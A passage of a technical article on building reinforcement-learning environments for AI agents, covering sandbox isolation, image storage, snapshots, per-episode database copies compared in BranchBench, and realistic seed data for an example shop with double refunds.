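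For short tasks without lasting state, DeepSeek also runs code in existing containers and cleans up afterwards as well as it can. This saves start-up time but isn't a true reset, so it is unsuitable for tasks where the agent installs software or leaves services running.

Containers have two drawbacks for a running application. Running Docker inside a container normally requires extra privileges, which weaken its isolation. Saving a container's memory is also awkward. DeepSeek can freeze a container and move its memory to disk, but this only lets the same container resume later and doesn't produce eight identical copies for a training group.

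Choosing containers can also affect which tasks exist. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a process in which an agent checks that a project can run completely inside a container before turning it into a training task, so the model never trains on projects that need more than a container.

### gVisor, microVMs and full virtual machines

gVisor, originally developed at Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program. It intercepts the container's system calls, handles most of them itself and passes only a small set on to the host, so an attacker would have to break gVisor first and then the host's kernel. The price is slower system calls, which matters for work that opens many small files, such as installing libraries, and some programs fail because gVisor does not support every kernel feature.

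A microVM runs its own complete Linux kernel. The best-known software for running microVMs is Firecracker, which Amazon built for its Lambda service. Firecracker provides virtual disks and network cards but leaves out support for BIOS, PCI, USB and graphics processors, according to *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026). This leaves less code to attack and less to initialize at startup. An agent can have full administrator rights inside a microVM, and can crash its kernel, without affecting anyone else.

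*Nanvix* (2026) presents a new operating system for microVMs. It starts 6 to 11 times faster than gVisor and about a hundred times faster than Firecracker booting Linux from scratch. By those ratios, gVisor starts very roughly ten times faster than a freshly booted microVM. The comparison used a tiny web program. For an environment with gigabytes of files and a database, loading the files and starting the services probably take longer than creating the isolation boundary.

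The larger overhead is memory. Each microVM holds a second kernel, and the guest and host may both cache the same disk data. DeepSeek's microVMs avoid this duplication by reading shared disks directly from the host's memory, which cut peak memory use by 40.2% in a test on a real training workload.

MicroVMs can run several containers, but Docker's usual storage method doesn't work on top of the stacked read-only layers that make up the file systems of DeepSeek's microVMs. Huang and colleagues therefore attach a separate writable disk for Docker's files.

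A full virtual machine is necessary only when the task needs a different operating system or a graphical display that a microVM can't provide. DeepSeek, for example, uses full virtual machines for Android. They have the highest overhead, and nothing in the shop requires one.

### Storing and loading the images

A collection of 20,000 tasks needs 40 TB of storage at 2 GB per image, or 2 TB at 100 MB per task, the size of a SWE-MiniSandbox environment. These totals apply only if the tasks share nothing. But an image consists of layers, and a registry, the server that stores images, keeps only one copy of each layer. SWE-smith's tasks need only 295 GB of images, about 6 MB per task, because many tasks share an image.

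Moving the images can be a bigger problem than storing them. An update with 16 tasks and eight episodes per task moves 32 GB if the eight episodes of each task run on one machine, and up to 256 GB if all 128 episodes run on different machines. Public registries also limit downloads, and a thousand simultaneous episodes would immediately hit the limits of Docker Hub, the main one. Prime Intellect therefore keeps its prebuilt images in its own registry next to the machines that run them.

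Keeping recently used container images on each machine has limited benefit. At DeepSeek, half of the images served no more than three environments within a job, and the images used during one week totaled more than 130 TB. But in DeepSeek's samples, programs read only a small share of an image's data, from 4.2% for JavaScript to 13.3% for Go.

DeepSeek therefore keeps images on a shared file system and fetches data only when a program reads it. Huang and colleagues tested this with 8,192 containers on ten machines. The job took about 35 minutes, the same as when every image was already on the local disk. When the machines had to download complete images first, the job took more than 60 minutes and wrote over 1,600 GB to each machine's disk, compared with about 700 GB when they fetched data on demand.

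DeepSeek also split each environment into three parts, which the system stacks when the environment starts: a base image with the operating system, a workspace with the task's code, and toolkits such as the agent's own tools. If a tool changes, DeepSeek rebuilds one part instead of every image that contains the tool. Stacking was also faster than unpacking an archive in each environment. The same recorded series of commands took 45 minutes with stacked parts and 79 minutes with archives. SWE-MiniSandbox does something similar to unpacking archives, which suggests it could become even faster without a stronger boundary. Yuan and colleagues name stacked file systems as future work.

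### What set-up time costs

If set-up takes 60 seconds, it makes up a third of an episode with two minutes of work but about 3% of one with 30 minutes of work. Cutting set-up to 15 seconds, the reduction that SWE-MiniSandbox achieved, would shorten the first episode by 25% and the second by 2.4%.

Yuan and colleagues ran episodes near the short end of the range, stopping each agent after 300 seconds. With containers and the smallest model, preparation took up 24% of the average episode. DeepSeek's containers have a median lifetime of 17.4 minutes, so a minute of set-up would be about 6% of that. A team with long tasks therefore gains little from an isolation boundary that is faster to set up, and may do better to save time on each command. In *Orchard*, which describes a Microsoft Research framework for training agents, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) report that the average command took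 0.28 seconds on their own system and 2.05 seconds on the commercial platform Modal. Their recorded episodes average 47.5 turns, so at one command per turn, an agent would wait about 13 seconds per episode on their system and 97 on Modal. That difference is larger than the one between SWE-MiniSandbox and containers.

Starting the services is usually the slow part of setting up a running application, and a snapshot avoids repeating it. The team boots a microVM once, starts the database and the application, waits until they are ready, and saves the disk and memory. Each episode then starts from the saved state. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes snapshots that can build on one another and resume within milliseconds. A restored microVM loads most of its memory only when a program uses it, so the first few commands may be slower. This also saves memory. The ratios in *Nanvix* imply that a restored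 microVM uses several times less than a freshly booted one.

Copies from one snapshot may start with the same random-number generator state, and their clocks may show the time when the team took the snapshot. In the shop, two copies could therefore generate the same "unique" key for different refunds. This is harmless if each episode has its own payment provider, but a shared provider will treat the second refund as a repeat and refuse to pay it. The environment should explicitly set the clock and the random-number generator's starting value, using the same values for every episode in a group.

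### Slow and interrupted episodes

The simplest training systems wait for every episode in an update to finish before changing the model, so the slowest episode determines how long the update takes. Half of DeepSeek's containers last no more than 18 minutes, but 1% last more than three hours. If each update used 128 episodes with durations drawn at random from that distribution, about 72% of updates (1 − 0.99¹²⁸) would take over three hours. The container lifetimes cover many kinds of work and include time spent waiting, so this calculation only illustrates how rare delays can slow most updates.

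A time limit is the easiest remedy for slow episodes, but it removes the tasks that need more time and rewards agents for hurrying. The alternative is asynchronous training, in which finished episodes go to the trainer while slower ones continue. The model may be updated several times before a slow episode ends, so part of the episode comes from an outdated version. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, loads new weights during an episode so that the later part comes from a more recent version, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

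Groups whose episodes all earn the same reward also waste environments. Orchard runs the episodes of a task in small batches and stops as soon as it can pick a group with a suitable mix of successes and failures. It sets aside episodes that broke off and uses them only if there aren't enough others. Stopping early saves work on tasks of medium difficulty, but on tasks that the model always or never solves, no mix appears and Orchard runs episodes up to its maximum. Because Orchard picks episodes by their outcome, the group's average reward no longer reflects how often the model succeeds.

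Long episodes are more likely to be interrupted, and DeepSeek's training jobs regularly lose their graphics processors to other work. In earlier versions, the program that passes commands from the model to the environment stopped along with the training job, while the environment kept running. DeepSeek recorded every command and its result, and after an interruption it replayed the recorded results instead of running the commands again. In the shop, rerunning a refund command would pay the customer twice. Since version 4.1, the program that passes on the commands runs next to the environment and keeps running when the training job is interrupted.

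DeepSeek frees memory during an interruption by freezing containers and replacing microVMs with snapshots. Either step can change how a time-dependent application behaves. If a container freezes while the shop's worker is waiting for the provider, the time limit may have passed when the container resumes, causing a double refund that the task's author never planned. A platform that pauses episodes should wait until no requests are in progress, or discard the episode.

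### Services that episodes may share

Sharing services across episodes saves memory and set-up time. It is safe if one episode can't change what the service returns to another, and if the service doesn't slow down noticeably under load. Read-only image storage and a fixed copy of a package library usually meet both conditions. Cursor's agents can search code by meaning as well as by exact text, and that search runs outside the environment because it depends on other services. Cursor also runs a separate copy of its product's backend for training, which gives agents the same tools that customers use without touching customers' systems.

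The shop's database, queue and payment records fail the first condition. If two episodes shared a provider, an agent could find another agent's payments and correct the wrong orders. Even log files can carry information between episodes if every agent can read them.

An outage in a shared service can affect every environment that uses it. Huang and colleagues warn that an outage makes agents fail tasks and so corrupts the reward. DeepSeek runs several instances of each supporting service, such as its package mirrors, and redirects traffic within seconds when one stops. Recording the state of every shared service during an episode would also let the team discard results from an outage.

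### Systems a team can use

Most open systems for running environments at scale build on Kubernetes, software that starts and monitors containers across many machines. Its basic unit is the pod, one or more containers that run together. At the start of each episode, Orchard's environment service creates a pod and copies into it a small program that receives the agent's commands. This works with existing Docker images, so a team doesn't have to rebuild thousands of them. Commands stay fast because they go directly to the pod, not through the Kubernetes control server.

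In a stress test, Orchard created 1,000 environments, ran four commands in each and deleted them all in 26 seconds without a failure. Each environment took an average of 11.75 seconds to create. But the images were already on every machine, so the test skipped the slowest part of a real start. Each environment was allowed 8 GB of memory, and if all of them had used their full allowance, they would have needed nearly eight times what the eight test machines had. The result shows that Orchard can manage many environments, but not that the same machines could run 1,000 demanding applications.

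Peng and colleagues estimate that running 128 environments for 240 hours costs $3,362 on rented machines, compared with $7,078 on the commercial services E2B and Daytona. The cost falls to $673 with spot machines, which cloud companies rent cheaply but may take back at any time. Spot machines are good value for short episodes, but a team running long ones needs snapshots or has to accept losing some work. The estimates compare only rental prices and leave out the work of running the cluster.

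JetBrains' *IdeGYM* is a similar open-source system, still in beta. It can load a project from a repository, an archive or an attached disk, build the image, and forward requests from the training program to the pods. It connects to existing training software, including verl and NeMo-Gym. JetBrains says training requires resets in under a second, but its product page gives no measurements, so a team should test reset times with its own images.

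Prime Intellect supplies the tasks and images as well. Its software separates the collection of tasks, the program that drives the agent and the system that runs the environments, so a team can change one without rewriting the others. All 23 of its task collections use the same interface. In one example run, Prime Intellect trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air on repository tasks for two days on six servers. Using its tasks and images is the quickest way to start with repository tasks, but a team with a running application still has to build its own environment.

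Cursor's platform, Anyrun, is closer to what the shop needs, although it is not publicly available. Each pod is a Firecracker microVM that can hold a full development environment, including a browser and a graphical display. A cluster can manage hundreds of thousands of pods and start more than 500 per second. Anyrun can also copy a running environment, including its memory, on the same machine or to another one. During training, Cursor saves environments mid-episode so that the grader can still examine the agent's work after a failure. The same platform runs the cloud agents that Cursor sells to customers. According to a write-up of a 2025 talk by the conference organiser AI Engineer, this meant the company did not have to build a separate imitation of a workspace for training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that a later model, Composer 2.5, followed the same training recipe.

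None of these systems compares how well agents learn behind different isolation boundaries, so the choice of boundary has to rest on safety, cost and what the application needs.

### A boundary for the shop

The small version of the task needs only the repository and a test, so a container inside a virtual machine is enough. The full-stack version should use one microVM per episode, with separate containers inside it for the web application, worker, queue, PostgreSQL, the two stand-ins and the agent's terminal. The main reason for putting them all in one microVM is that a snapshot of it captures the database, the queue and the provider's records at the same moment, so they always match.

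The agent needs to restart the worker, but it should not have general control over Docker, since that would also let it change the provider's records. A small command that restarts only the application and the worker is safer. A kernel fault could still let the agent reach the provider's container, but the damage would stay within that episode. A team that wants stronger separation can put the provider in a second microVM, but must then save both machines at the same moment.

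MicroVMs need hardware support for virtualisation, which some rented machines don't offer. On those machines, containers behind gVisor are the next best choice, provided the team checks PostgreSQL's speed and tests the snapshots. If each microVM needs 4 GB of memory, an update with 128 episodes takes 512 GB, about a third of the 1.5 TB of memory in each machine DeepSeek used to test its microVMs. The database is harder to fit, since a full copy for every episode would fill about three-quarters of such a machine's 3.4 TB disk.

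## Giving every episode its own database

The database is the hardest part of the shop's environment to copy, because 128 full copies would take about 2.6 TB. Sharing one database among all the episodes would take the least storage, but then one agent's changes would alter another agent's task and reward.

Suppose eight episodes of the refund task share a database. One agent adds the missing payments, and the other seven find the orders already corrected. A grader that checks the orders gives all eight a reward of 1, so the group provides no training signal. If two agents finish and pass before a third deletes the refunds table by mistake, the remaining five fail as well, and training makes whatever they were doing less likely. Running the episodes one after another doesn't help unless you restore the database between them.

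In *BIRD-RL*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair faulty database queries, in episodes that took turns using a pool of SQLite databases. Standard training software treats each command as a separate request, so an agent's second command may reach a different copy of the database, without the changes made by the first. The researchers argue that both this and leftovers from earlier episodes make training unstable.

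### What each method does

The methods below are ordered roughly from simplest to most complex. Copy-on-write means copies share data until one of them changes it. A write-ahead log is the file where a database records each change before applying it to the tables.

| Method | Creation | First read | First write | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction rollback | Opens a transaction and copies nothing | Reads the shared tables | Adds a private version of the row | Cancels the changes; old row versions stay until a later cleanup |
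| Reloading a dump | Inserts every row and rebuilds every index | Normal | Normal | Removes the whole copy |
| File or template copy | Copies every byte | Normal | Normal | Removes the whole copy |
| File-system clone | Copies only the list of disk blocks | Reads the shared block | Writes the changed block to a new place | Frees the blocks that only this copy used |
| Block-level copy-on-write | Copies a map of blocks, then starts a database server | Reads the shared block, sometimes over a network | Copies a block of 4 to 64 KB | Stops the server and frees its private blocks |
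| Branch from the write-ahead log (Neon) | Marks a position in the log, then starts a server | Rebuilds the page from the log, unless a cache holds it | Adds a record to the branch's own log | Stops the server; shared log records stay while other branches need them |
| Content-addressed tree (Dolt) | Adds a pointer to the root of a tree | Follows the tree from the root to the row | Copies the parts of the tree that lead to the row | Removes the pointer; the data stays until a later cleanup |

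### Rolling back a transaction

A transaction is a group of changes that a database accepts or cancels together. The environment opens one before the episode, sends all the agent's commands through it and cancels it at the end. PostgreSQL stores the agent's changes as new row versions that other connections can't see.

This works only if the agent has a single connection and never ends the transaction. If the agent runs COMMIT, the changes become permanent. The shop can't work this way because its web application commits its own changes, and its worker uses another connection, so it couldn't read a refund that the web application had not committed.

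Episodes can also block each other. If two update the same order, the second has to wait until the first ends. PostgreSQL can undo most schema changes, but it locks the table until the transaction ends, so one agent that adds a column may hold up all the others. A rollback also doesn't reset the counters that number new rows, so a later episode's first new order may get a different number.

*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) adds that databases are designed for short transactions. A transaction that stays open for a long time prevents the database from clearing old row versions, and an episode can easily last half an hour. Rollback is therefore best for short exercises in which the agent writes SQL through one connection and the environment rejects commands that end the transaction.

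### Full copies

A dump is a file of commands that rebuild a database. Once it has loaded, the agent has a complete database and can commit, change the schema and open multiple connections. Loading is slow because PostgreSQL has to insert every row and rebuild every index. A dump is still a good format for storing the seed data, since a team can load it into a newer version of PostgreSQL and then copy the loaded database using a faster method.

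Copying the finished data files skips that work. SQLite keeps a database in a single file, so a copy takes one command. Pandya and colleagues give every episode in Echoverse its own copy of the SQLite database, and they used the same method to reset environments in their reinforcement-learning run, which ran 128 episodes at a time. If an agent ruins its copy, the system discards it. Their largest database has about four million rows, so full copies can support real training as long as the database is modest in size.

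In PostgreSQL, each episode's database can be created from a template. Nobody may be connected to the template during the copy, which would be inconvenient in a live company, but a training team can keep an idle template for this purpose. Copying the files of a running database by hand is unsafe because the newest changes may exist only in memory or in a separate log file.

All databases on one PostgreSQL server share its memory, settings and user accounts, and a restart interrupts them all. If the task lets the agent restart the server or change its settings, each episode needs its own server as well as its own data.

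The main limit is the size of the database. Yuan and colleagues allowed 2,000 MB per second of disk bandwidth for unpacking environments. At that speed, writing one copy of a 20 GB database takes 10 seconds, and writing 128 copies to the same disk takes about 21 minutes.

### Clones that share unchanged data

Some file systems, including XFS and Btrfs, can clone a file without copying its contents. PostgreSQL 18 can use this feature to create a database from a template. According to Ang and colleagues, the clone has to stay on the same PostgreSQL server as the original, and creating it requires closing all connections to the original. An idle template has no connections to close. A team that wants a separate server for each episode can stop the original server, clone its whole data directory and start a new server on each clone.

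The agent can commit, change the schema and open several connections, just as with a full copy, but a small change can copy a lot of data. This often happens in containers, which usually store files in stacked layers. The first change to a file copies the entire file into the container's private layer, which Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues (2026), in *BunshinRL*, warn can take a lot of resources for large files. PostgreSQL splits big tables into files of up to 1 GB, so if the database is part of the container image, correcting one order may copy a gigabyte. The data files belong on a separate disk that supports clones.

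PostgreSQL can also write during a read. When it first reads a recently added row, it may mark the row as committed, which changes the page that holds the row. If the team clones a freshly loaded database, every episode that scans a large table could therefore make a private copy of that table. Running PostgreSQL's cleanup command, VACUUM, on the template before cloning avoids most of this copying.

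Block-level copy-on-write does the same thing below the file system. It treats a database's blocks like any others, so it works with unmodified PostgreSQL and handles anything the agent does in SQL. But changing a few bytes still copies a whole block. The microVM disk snapshot that the previous section recommended for the shop usually works this way.

Hosted services such as TigerData and Xata build block-level copying into storage that many machines share. Copying the block map is quick, but the service then has to start a database server for the new branch and connect to it. In BranchBench, this made branch creation so slow on both services that Ang and colleagues left them out of the later speed tests. A snapshot of a running microVM avoids having to start and connect to a new server.

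### Branches in Neon and Dolt

Neon and Dolt build branching into the database's own storage. Part of the demand for branching comes from agents. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents on Neon's service created 20 times more branches and performed 50 times more rollbacks than people did. It concludes that making a full copy for each branch would take far too many resources. The figures aren't specific to training runs.

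Neon runs PostgreSQL but sends the write-ahead log to separate storage servers, which rebuild each page of data from it. A branch starts at a marked position in this log. The parent and the branch share everything before that point, and each adds its own records after it. The branch therefore needs little extra storage at first, but Neon also starts a separate computing instance for it. An agent can commit, change the schema and open several connections on its branch. The first read of a page may be slow, since the storage servers may have to replay a chain of log records and send the page over the network. Neon must also keep old log records for as long as an old branch needs them, so failing to delete an episode's branch can waste storage. The main limits are the number of branches that can run at once and the time it takes to start one.

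Dolt stores its data in a tree and identifies each part by a hash, a short code computed from the contents. Two branches with identical data therefore point to the same parts. When a row changes, Dolt copies the part that contains it and every part on the path up to the root. Identical hashes mean identical data, so Dolt can compare two branches quickly. This could help a grader that compares the database before and after an episode.

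BranchBench used DoltgreSQL, the version of Dolt that accepts PostgreSQL's commands. The agent can commit and change the schema on its own branch, but all the branches share one server process and compete for its processor and disk. DoltgreSQL is also a different engine from PostgreSQL. A widely used Python library for PostgreSQL produced errors when Ang and colleagues first ran DoltgreSQL, and Dolt's developers had to fix a bug. For an application like the shop, whose behaviour depends on how PostgreSQL handles simultaneous changes, a different engine may add faults or hide the one the agent has to find.

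Another possible design relies on the row versions that databases already keep for transactions, and treats a branch as a point in time plus its own later changes. Ang and colleagues knew of no system that worked this way, but *Zeta-Lite* (Zhang, 2026) has since presented an early version for web browsers. It keeps all its data in memory and can't yet save its branches, so it is no use for a 20 GB shop. Zhang also points out that PGlite, a version of PostgreSQL for browsers, runs only one transaction at a time. Giving every episode of the shop a tiny PGlite database would therefore rule out faults that arise when the web application and the worker change data at the same time.

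### What BranchBench found

BranchBench, published in April 2026, is the broadest comparison of these methods. Ang and colleagues tested Neon, DoltgreSQL, TigerData, Xata and two methods in plain PostgreSQL: file-system clones and transactions with savepoints (points a transaction can roll back to). They wrote five workloads that imitate agents exploring possible solutions. In each step, a worker creates a branch, changes it, runs queries on it and sometimes deletes it.

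The workloads differ in how their branches form a tree. In software development, five workers branch from each other's results. Failure reproduction replays past changes until an error appears. Data cleaning tries alternative corrections. Tree search goes up to 25 branches deep, and simulation creates 1,000 branches from one root. Each run could last up to two hours. The table gives the number of steps completed where the paper reports it.

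| System | Software development (100 steps) | Failure reproduction (10) | Data cleaning (200) | Tree search (1,000) | Simulation (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neon | 25 | All | 26 | 33 | 348 |
| Dolt | All | All | All | 170 | Unknown |
| TigerData | Some | All | 16 | Some | Failed |
| Xata | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| PostgreSQL clones | Failed | All | Failed | Failed | All |
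| PostgreSQL transactions | Failed | All | Failed | Failed | All |

No system completed all five. Some failures had little to do with the copying method. Xata's staff disabled the researchers' access during the tests, and TigerData limited how often they could call its service. Neon's hosted service allowed at most 20 running branches at once. When it refused a new branch, the benchmark counted the step as failed and moved on.

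Neon and Dolt ran the widest range of workloads but have opposite weaknesses. Neon took about 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and about 1,500 times as long to switch to one. Dolt's reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated, with the largest slowdowns on queries that read a range of rows. When only one branch was active, however, the number of other branches did not affect read speed in either system. With several branches active, Neon's total read speed kept rising up to its limit of 20 active branches, while Dolt's stopped rising at four.

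The comparison isn't entirely fair to Neon. Ang and colleagues could not get its open-source version to run properly, so they used the hosted service over a network, while Dolt ran on a machine they controlled. Some of Neon's delay therefore comes from the network, although they attribute most of it to starting a computing instance for each branch. A company running Neon's software in its own data centre might see a smaller gap.

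### What the simulation workload implies for training

The Simulation workload looks closest to training. Each of its 1,000 workers creates one branch from the same starting database, makes 50 changes, runs a query and deletes the branch. Training episodes also start from one prepared state, and ordinary group-relative training doesn't create further branches from an episode's database.

Only the two plain PostgreSQL methods, transactions and clones, completed this workload. Ang and colleagues explain that transactions succeed here because each branch disappears as soon as its query has run, so no worker has to return to it. Transactions failed on the workloads with deeper trees because returning to an earlier savepoint cancels everything after it. Cloning fails when workers are still connected to the database they need to copy, which doesn't happen here because the workload is flat and its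 root is idle. With about 1,000 active branches, Dolt's reads became so slow that it did not shut down properly at the time limit. Neon completed about a third of the steps, which counts as a failure partly because the workload ends by comparing all the results, a step that training doesn't have.

Simple methods can therefore beat specialised databases for making many short-lived copies of one starting point. The result doesn't show that transactions are suitable for training, because the benchmark's workers run a fixed series of SQL commands. An agent in the shop works through a web application and a worker that commit on their own connections, so rolling back one transaction wouldn't undo all their changes. Clones don't have that problem, so they are the better candidate.

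BranchBench models a single task with no other users, and its workers send commands without pausing. An agent in training spends most of its time waiting for the model, so 128 episodes might strain a shared Dolt server much less than 128 benchmark workers would. BranchBench did not measure reinforcement learning, and nobody else appears to have tested whether this is true.

### Reusing copies

A team can also make fewer copies. Qu and colleagues prepare a pool of copies of each SQLite database before training starts:

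1. At the start of an episode, the system assigns it a free copy and an identifier. Every command with that identifier goes to that copy.
2. The episode keeps the copy until the agent submits its answer. If an episode breaks off, a time limit returns its copy to the pool.
3. If the agent has changed the data, the system marks the copy as needing a reset.
4. The system restores a marked copy only when another episode needs it.

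In their training run, only 9.25% of episodes changed the data, so most copies needed no reset. The pool read and wrote 236 GiB during training, while a fresh database for every episode would have required 2.94 TiB, nearly 13 times as much. Preparing the pool took another 69 GiB, which lowers the ratio to about 10. The saving also makes the reward more reliable, because commands time out and episodes fail when the disk can't keep up.

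The shop would gain much less from a pool because its agent is supposed to correct orders, so every successful episode changes the database and nearly every copy would need a reset. A pool is more useful for tasks that mostly search and report. The system must also detect changes reliably. Searching the agent's commands for words such as UPDATE isn't enough, because a PostgreSQL query that looks like a read can call a function that writes. Resetting after every episode is safer unless the agent's account has read-only access.

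The same study has some evidence that practice on live databases helps. After three stages of training without such practice, its smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 40.6% of 500 SQL repair problems. After a final stage of reinforcement learning on the database copies, it solved 44.4%. Its success rate hardly changed on problems about ordinary queries, from 45.8% to 46.1%, but rose from 36.0% to 45.3% on problems about managing data. The overall gain is only 19 problems, and the final stage also gave the model more training, so the study can't separate the effect of the live databases from that of extra practice.

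### Keeping the database, files, queue and cache consistent

A snapshot has to capture, at the same moment, the database and everything else the running session depends on. Otherwise the episode starts in a broken state, even if the database copy is perfect. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a Python program with an open database connection. If the system copies only the database, the program may keep using a cached version of the old schema. If it copies only the program, both copies of the program write to the same database, so changes made by one affect the other.

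The simplest solution is to put all the parts inside one boundary and stop them together. Huang and colleagues built BunshinRL to do this for containers. It briefly freezes every program, records the programs' memory and open files, takes a snapshot of the file system, and then lets the programs continue. It can then start several copies that share unchanged memory. Connections inside the environment survive, including one between a browser and a local web server. Connections to outside services have to close, because a remote server can't treat several copies as the same client. Restoring a snapshot also can't undo a payment already sent to an outside service.

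BunshinRL trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the shopping site of WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites. Each container held the shop, its database and the browser. BunshinRL's peak memory use was 43% lower than that of a system based on microVMs, but containers provide weaker isolation than microVMs.

A freeze can also be quick. In early results from Ang and colleagues, a tool called Checkpoint-lite saved 1 GB of memory and files in 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for a standard container tool. Saving only the file system took 66 milliseconds, regardless of its size.

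BunshinRL also takes snapshots during an episode. Agents often begin the same task with the same commands, so a later episode that repeats them can continue from a saved state. Together with a second technique, which runs predicted commands in advance, this cut one pass through a set of desktop tasks from 20.8 to 17.0 minutes without changing the average reward. Huang and colleagues caution that sharing one random outcome among several episodes can alter what the model learns. In the shop, that outcome might be a payment that happened to time out.

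If the parts run on separate machines, the team has to stop the work before copying anything. For the shop, the procedure would be:

1. Block new requests to the web application and stop the worker from taking new jobs.
2. Wait until running jobs finish and the payment provider has answered every request.
3. Make the queue, the provider's records and the database write everything to disk, then shut them down.
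4. Copy all the disks. The order doesn't matter because nothing is changing.
5. Start one copy and check that the records agree. Each refund that the database lists as waiting should have one job in the queue, and each refund listed as paid should appear in the provider's records.

This takes minutes, but the team does it only once for each version of the starting state. The last step needs to handle the double refunds separately, because for those refunds the provider's records are supposed to show a payment that the shop's database lacks. The check should pass only if those differences, and no others, are present.

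A cache keeps recent results in memory so that the application does not have to compute them again. Emptying the cache is easier than copying it. Every episode then starts with an empty cache, though its first requests will be slower. If the fault in the task involves outdated cached data, the snapshot has to include the cache.

### Disk space for the shop

With full copies, 128 episodes on a 20 GB database need 128 × 20 = 2,560 GB. With copy-on-write, they share one 20 GB original. If each episode changes 1% of the data, it adds 0.2 GB, and the total is 20 + 128 × 0.2 = 45.6 GB. Over a run of 80 updates, full copies would write about 205 TB to disk, while copy-on-write would write about 2 TB. If the episodes run on eight machines, each machine needs its own original, so the storage in use at any moment rises to about 186 GB.

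The 1% refers to disk blocks, and changing 1% of the rows can change far more than 1% of the blocks. Suppose each 8 KB page holds 80 orders and the agent changes 1% of all orders, scattered at random. About 55% of the pages (1 − 0.99⁸⁰) then contain at least one changed order. The 128 episodes would need roughly 1,430 GB, more than half the space of full copies. With 64 KB blocks, nearly every block would change, leaving almost no saving.

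The refund task should stay well below that, since only some customers received a double refund. If an agent corrects 500 orders and each correction touches ten pages, it changes about 40 MB. But an agent that adds a column and fills it in for every order rewrites the whole table. The team should set a disk limit for each episode and measure what real episodes use, because a full disk can stop every episode on the machine.

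Cloning files saves disk space but not necessarily memory. Linux normally caches each clone separately, even where the clones share blocks on disk, so 128 agents that scan the same table may fill the host's memory with identical pages. BunshinRL avoids this by having its copies read unchanged files from one shared layer. DeepSeek's microVMs achieve a similar result by reading shared disks directly from the host's memory.

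### Choosing a method by size

The boundaries in this table are rough and depend on the speed of the disks.

| Database size | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1 GB | Full copy of a SQLite file or PostgreSQL template | 128 copies take at most 128 GB and about a minute to write |
| From 1 GB to several hundred GB | One prepared original on each machine, with file-system clones or microVM disk snapshots | Each episode stores only its changes, and PostgreSQL itself stays the same |
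| Too large for one machine's disk | A smaller set of related records; failing that, copy-on-write branches on shared storage | Every machine needs access to the original, and few tasks need all of it |

For a small database, giving each episode a full copy is usually enough. This approach is easy to understand and leaves nothing shared between episodes. If most episodes only read, a pool like the one in BIRD-RL saves further work.

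The shop belongs in the middle row, with its database inside the same microVM as the queue and the provider's records. The system should keep an episode's disk until the grader has read the final state, then delete it. It should also delete the disks of episodes that ended early, or they will slowly fill the machine's storage.

For very large databases, a team should test a hosted branching service with the number of episodes it plans to run, since a limit of 20 active branches would rule out an update that needs 128. Dolt makes sense if the real application already uses it. It also suits tasks that are mainly about data, if quick comparisons between versions matter more than fast reads.

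## Filling the environment with data

Every copying method starts from one prepared original, and the team has to decide which records, called seed data, to put in it. Seed data can come from four sources, and many teams will need a mixture.

| Source | How the team makes it | What stays realistic | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production copy | Restore a backup of the live database | Everything, including faults nobody has noticed | The agent, and anyone who reads its episodes, can see real customers |
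| Masked or reduced copy | Select related records, then replace names and keys | Most patterns, old formats and odd cases | Some people remain identifiable |
| Public dataset | Download it and fit it to the application's tables | Volume and variety | Private records, such as payments, are missing |
| Invented records | Generate them with a program or a language model | Only what the authors thought of | The data is too tidy |

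### What thin data hides in the shop

Suppose the shop's environment contains 500 customers with one order each, and the team has planted 20 double refunds. An agent could find them all by flagging every order that has two refunds in the provider's records. In the real shop, that rule would also flag orders where the customer returned two items and was correctly refunded for each. The table shows the kinds of order the agent has to tell apart.

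| Kind of order | Shop's database | Provider's records |
|---|---|---|
| Double refund | One failed refund, one successful | Two payments |
| Retry after a real failure | One failed refund, one successful | One payment |
| Two returned items | Two successful refunds | Two payments |
| Refund in an old format | An amount in the orders table, nothing in the refunds table | One payment |

If the seed data has no ordinary retries, the agent can find the double refunds in the shop's database without checking the payment provider's records. If the data has no partial refunds, the agent can find them by counting the refund payments on each order. This rule earns full reward on such data, so training reinforces it. But if a real shop had 300 double refunds and 900 orders with two items refunded separately, the rule would flag 1,200 orders, three-quarters of them wrongly.

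A better rule flags an order if the provider has made more payments than the shop has recorded as successful refunds. Old records can break this rule too. If the shop kept refunds in the orders table until 2022, an agent that searches only the newer refunds table will find no recorded refund to match the payment in each older case, and will report thousands of double refunds that never happened.

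### Using a production copy

A backup of the live database already contains all four kinds of order, so the team doesn't have to design them. But the agent can read every customer's address and copy it into a command, and if the training system saves whole episodes, the addresses end up in its logs. The backup may also contain working access keys. If a customer asks the company to delete their data, the team has to find every snapshot and every saved episode that includes it.

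Data can leak before any model is trained on it. IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* describes a project at Meta that collected employees' keystrokes and mouse movements for training. Material that was supposed to be anonymous, reportedly including private conversations and performance records, became accessible to more people inside the company than intended, and Meta suspended the project.

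A production copy also has no answer key, because nobody knows for certain which orders received a double refund. Most teams are best off leaving the copy in the company's protected systems and collecting statistics from it, such as how many refunds needed a retry and which formats each year's records use. They can then use those statistics to make safer data.

### Reducing a copy without breaking it

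A smaller copy exposes fewer people and takes less space, but its records must still refer to each other correctly. Taking a random 1% of each table fails, because an order in the sample has only a 1% chance of finding its customer there. It would also reduce 300 double refunds to about three. Subsetting, which selects related records together, avoids both problems:

1. Choose the starting records. For the shop, these are customers with each kind of refund, plus a random sample of other customers.
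2. Add everything those records refer to. An order needs its customer and its products.
3. Add the records that refer to them, but only where a workflow needs them. The team should copy a customer's orders and refunds, but not every other order for the same products, or the selection will spread to nearly the whole database.
4. Follow the references that the database does not enforce. A job in the queue may contain an order number in its text, and the provider's records contain the refund's key.
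5. Load the result with the database's reference checks switched on, and run the application on it.

### Replacing names and keys

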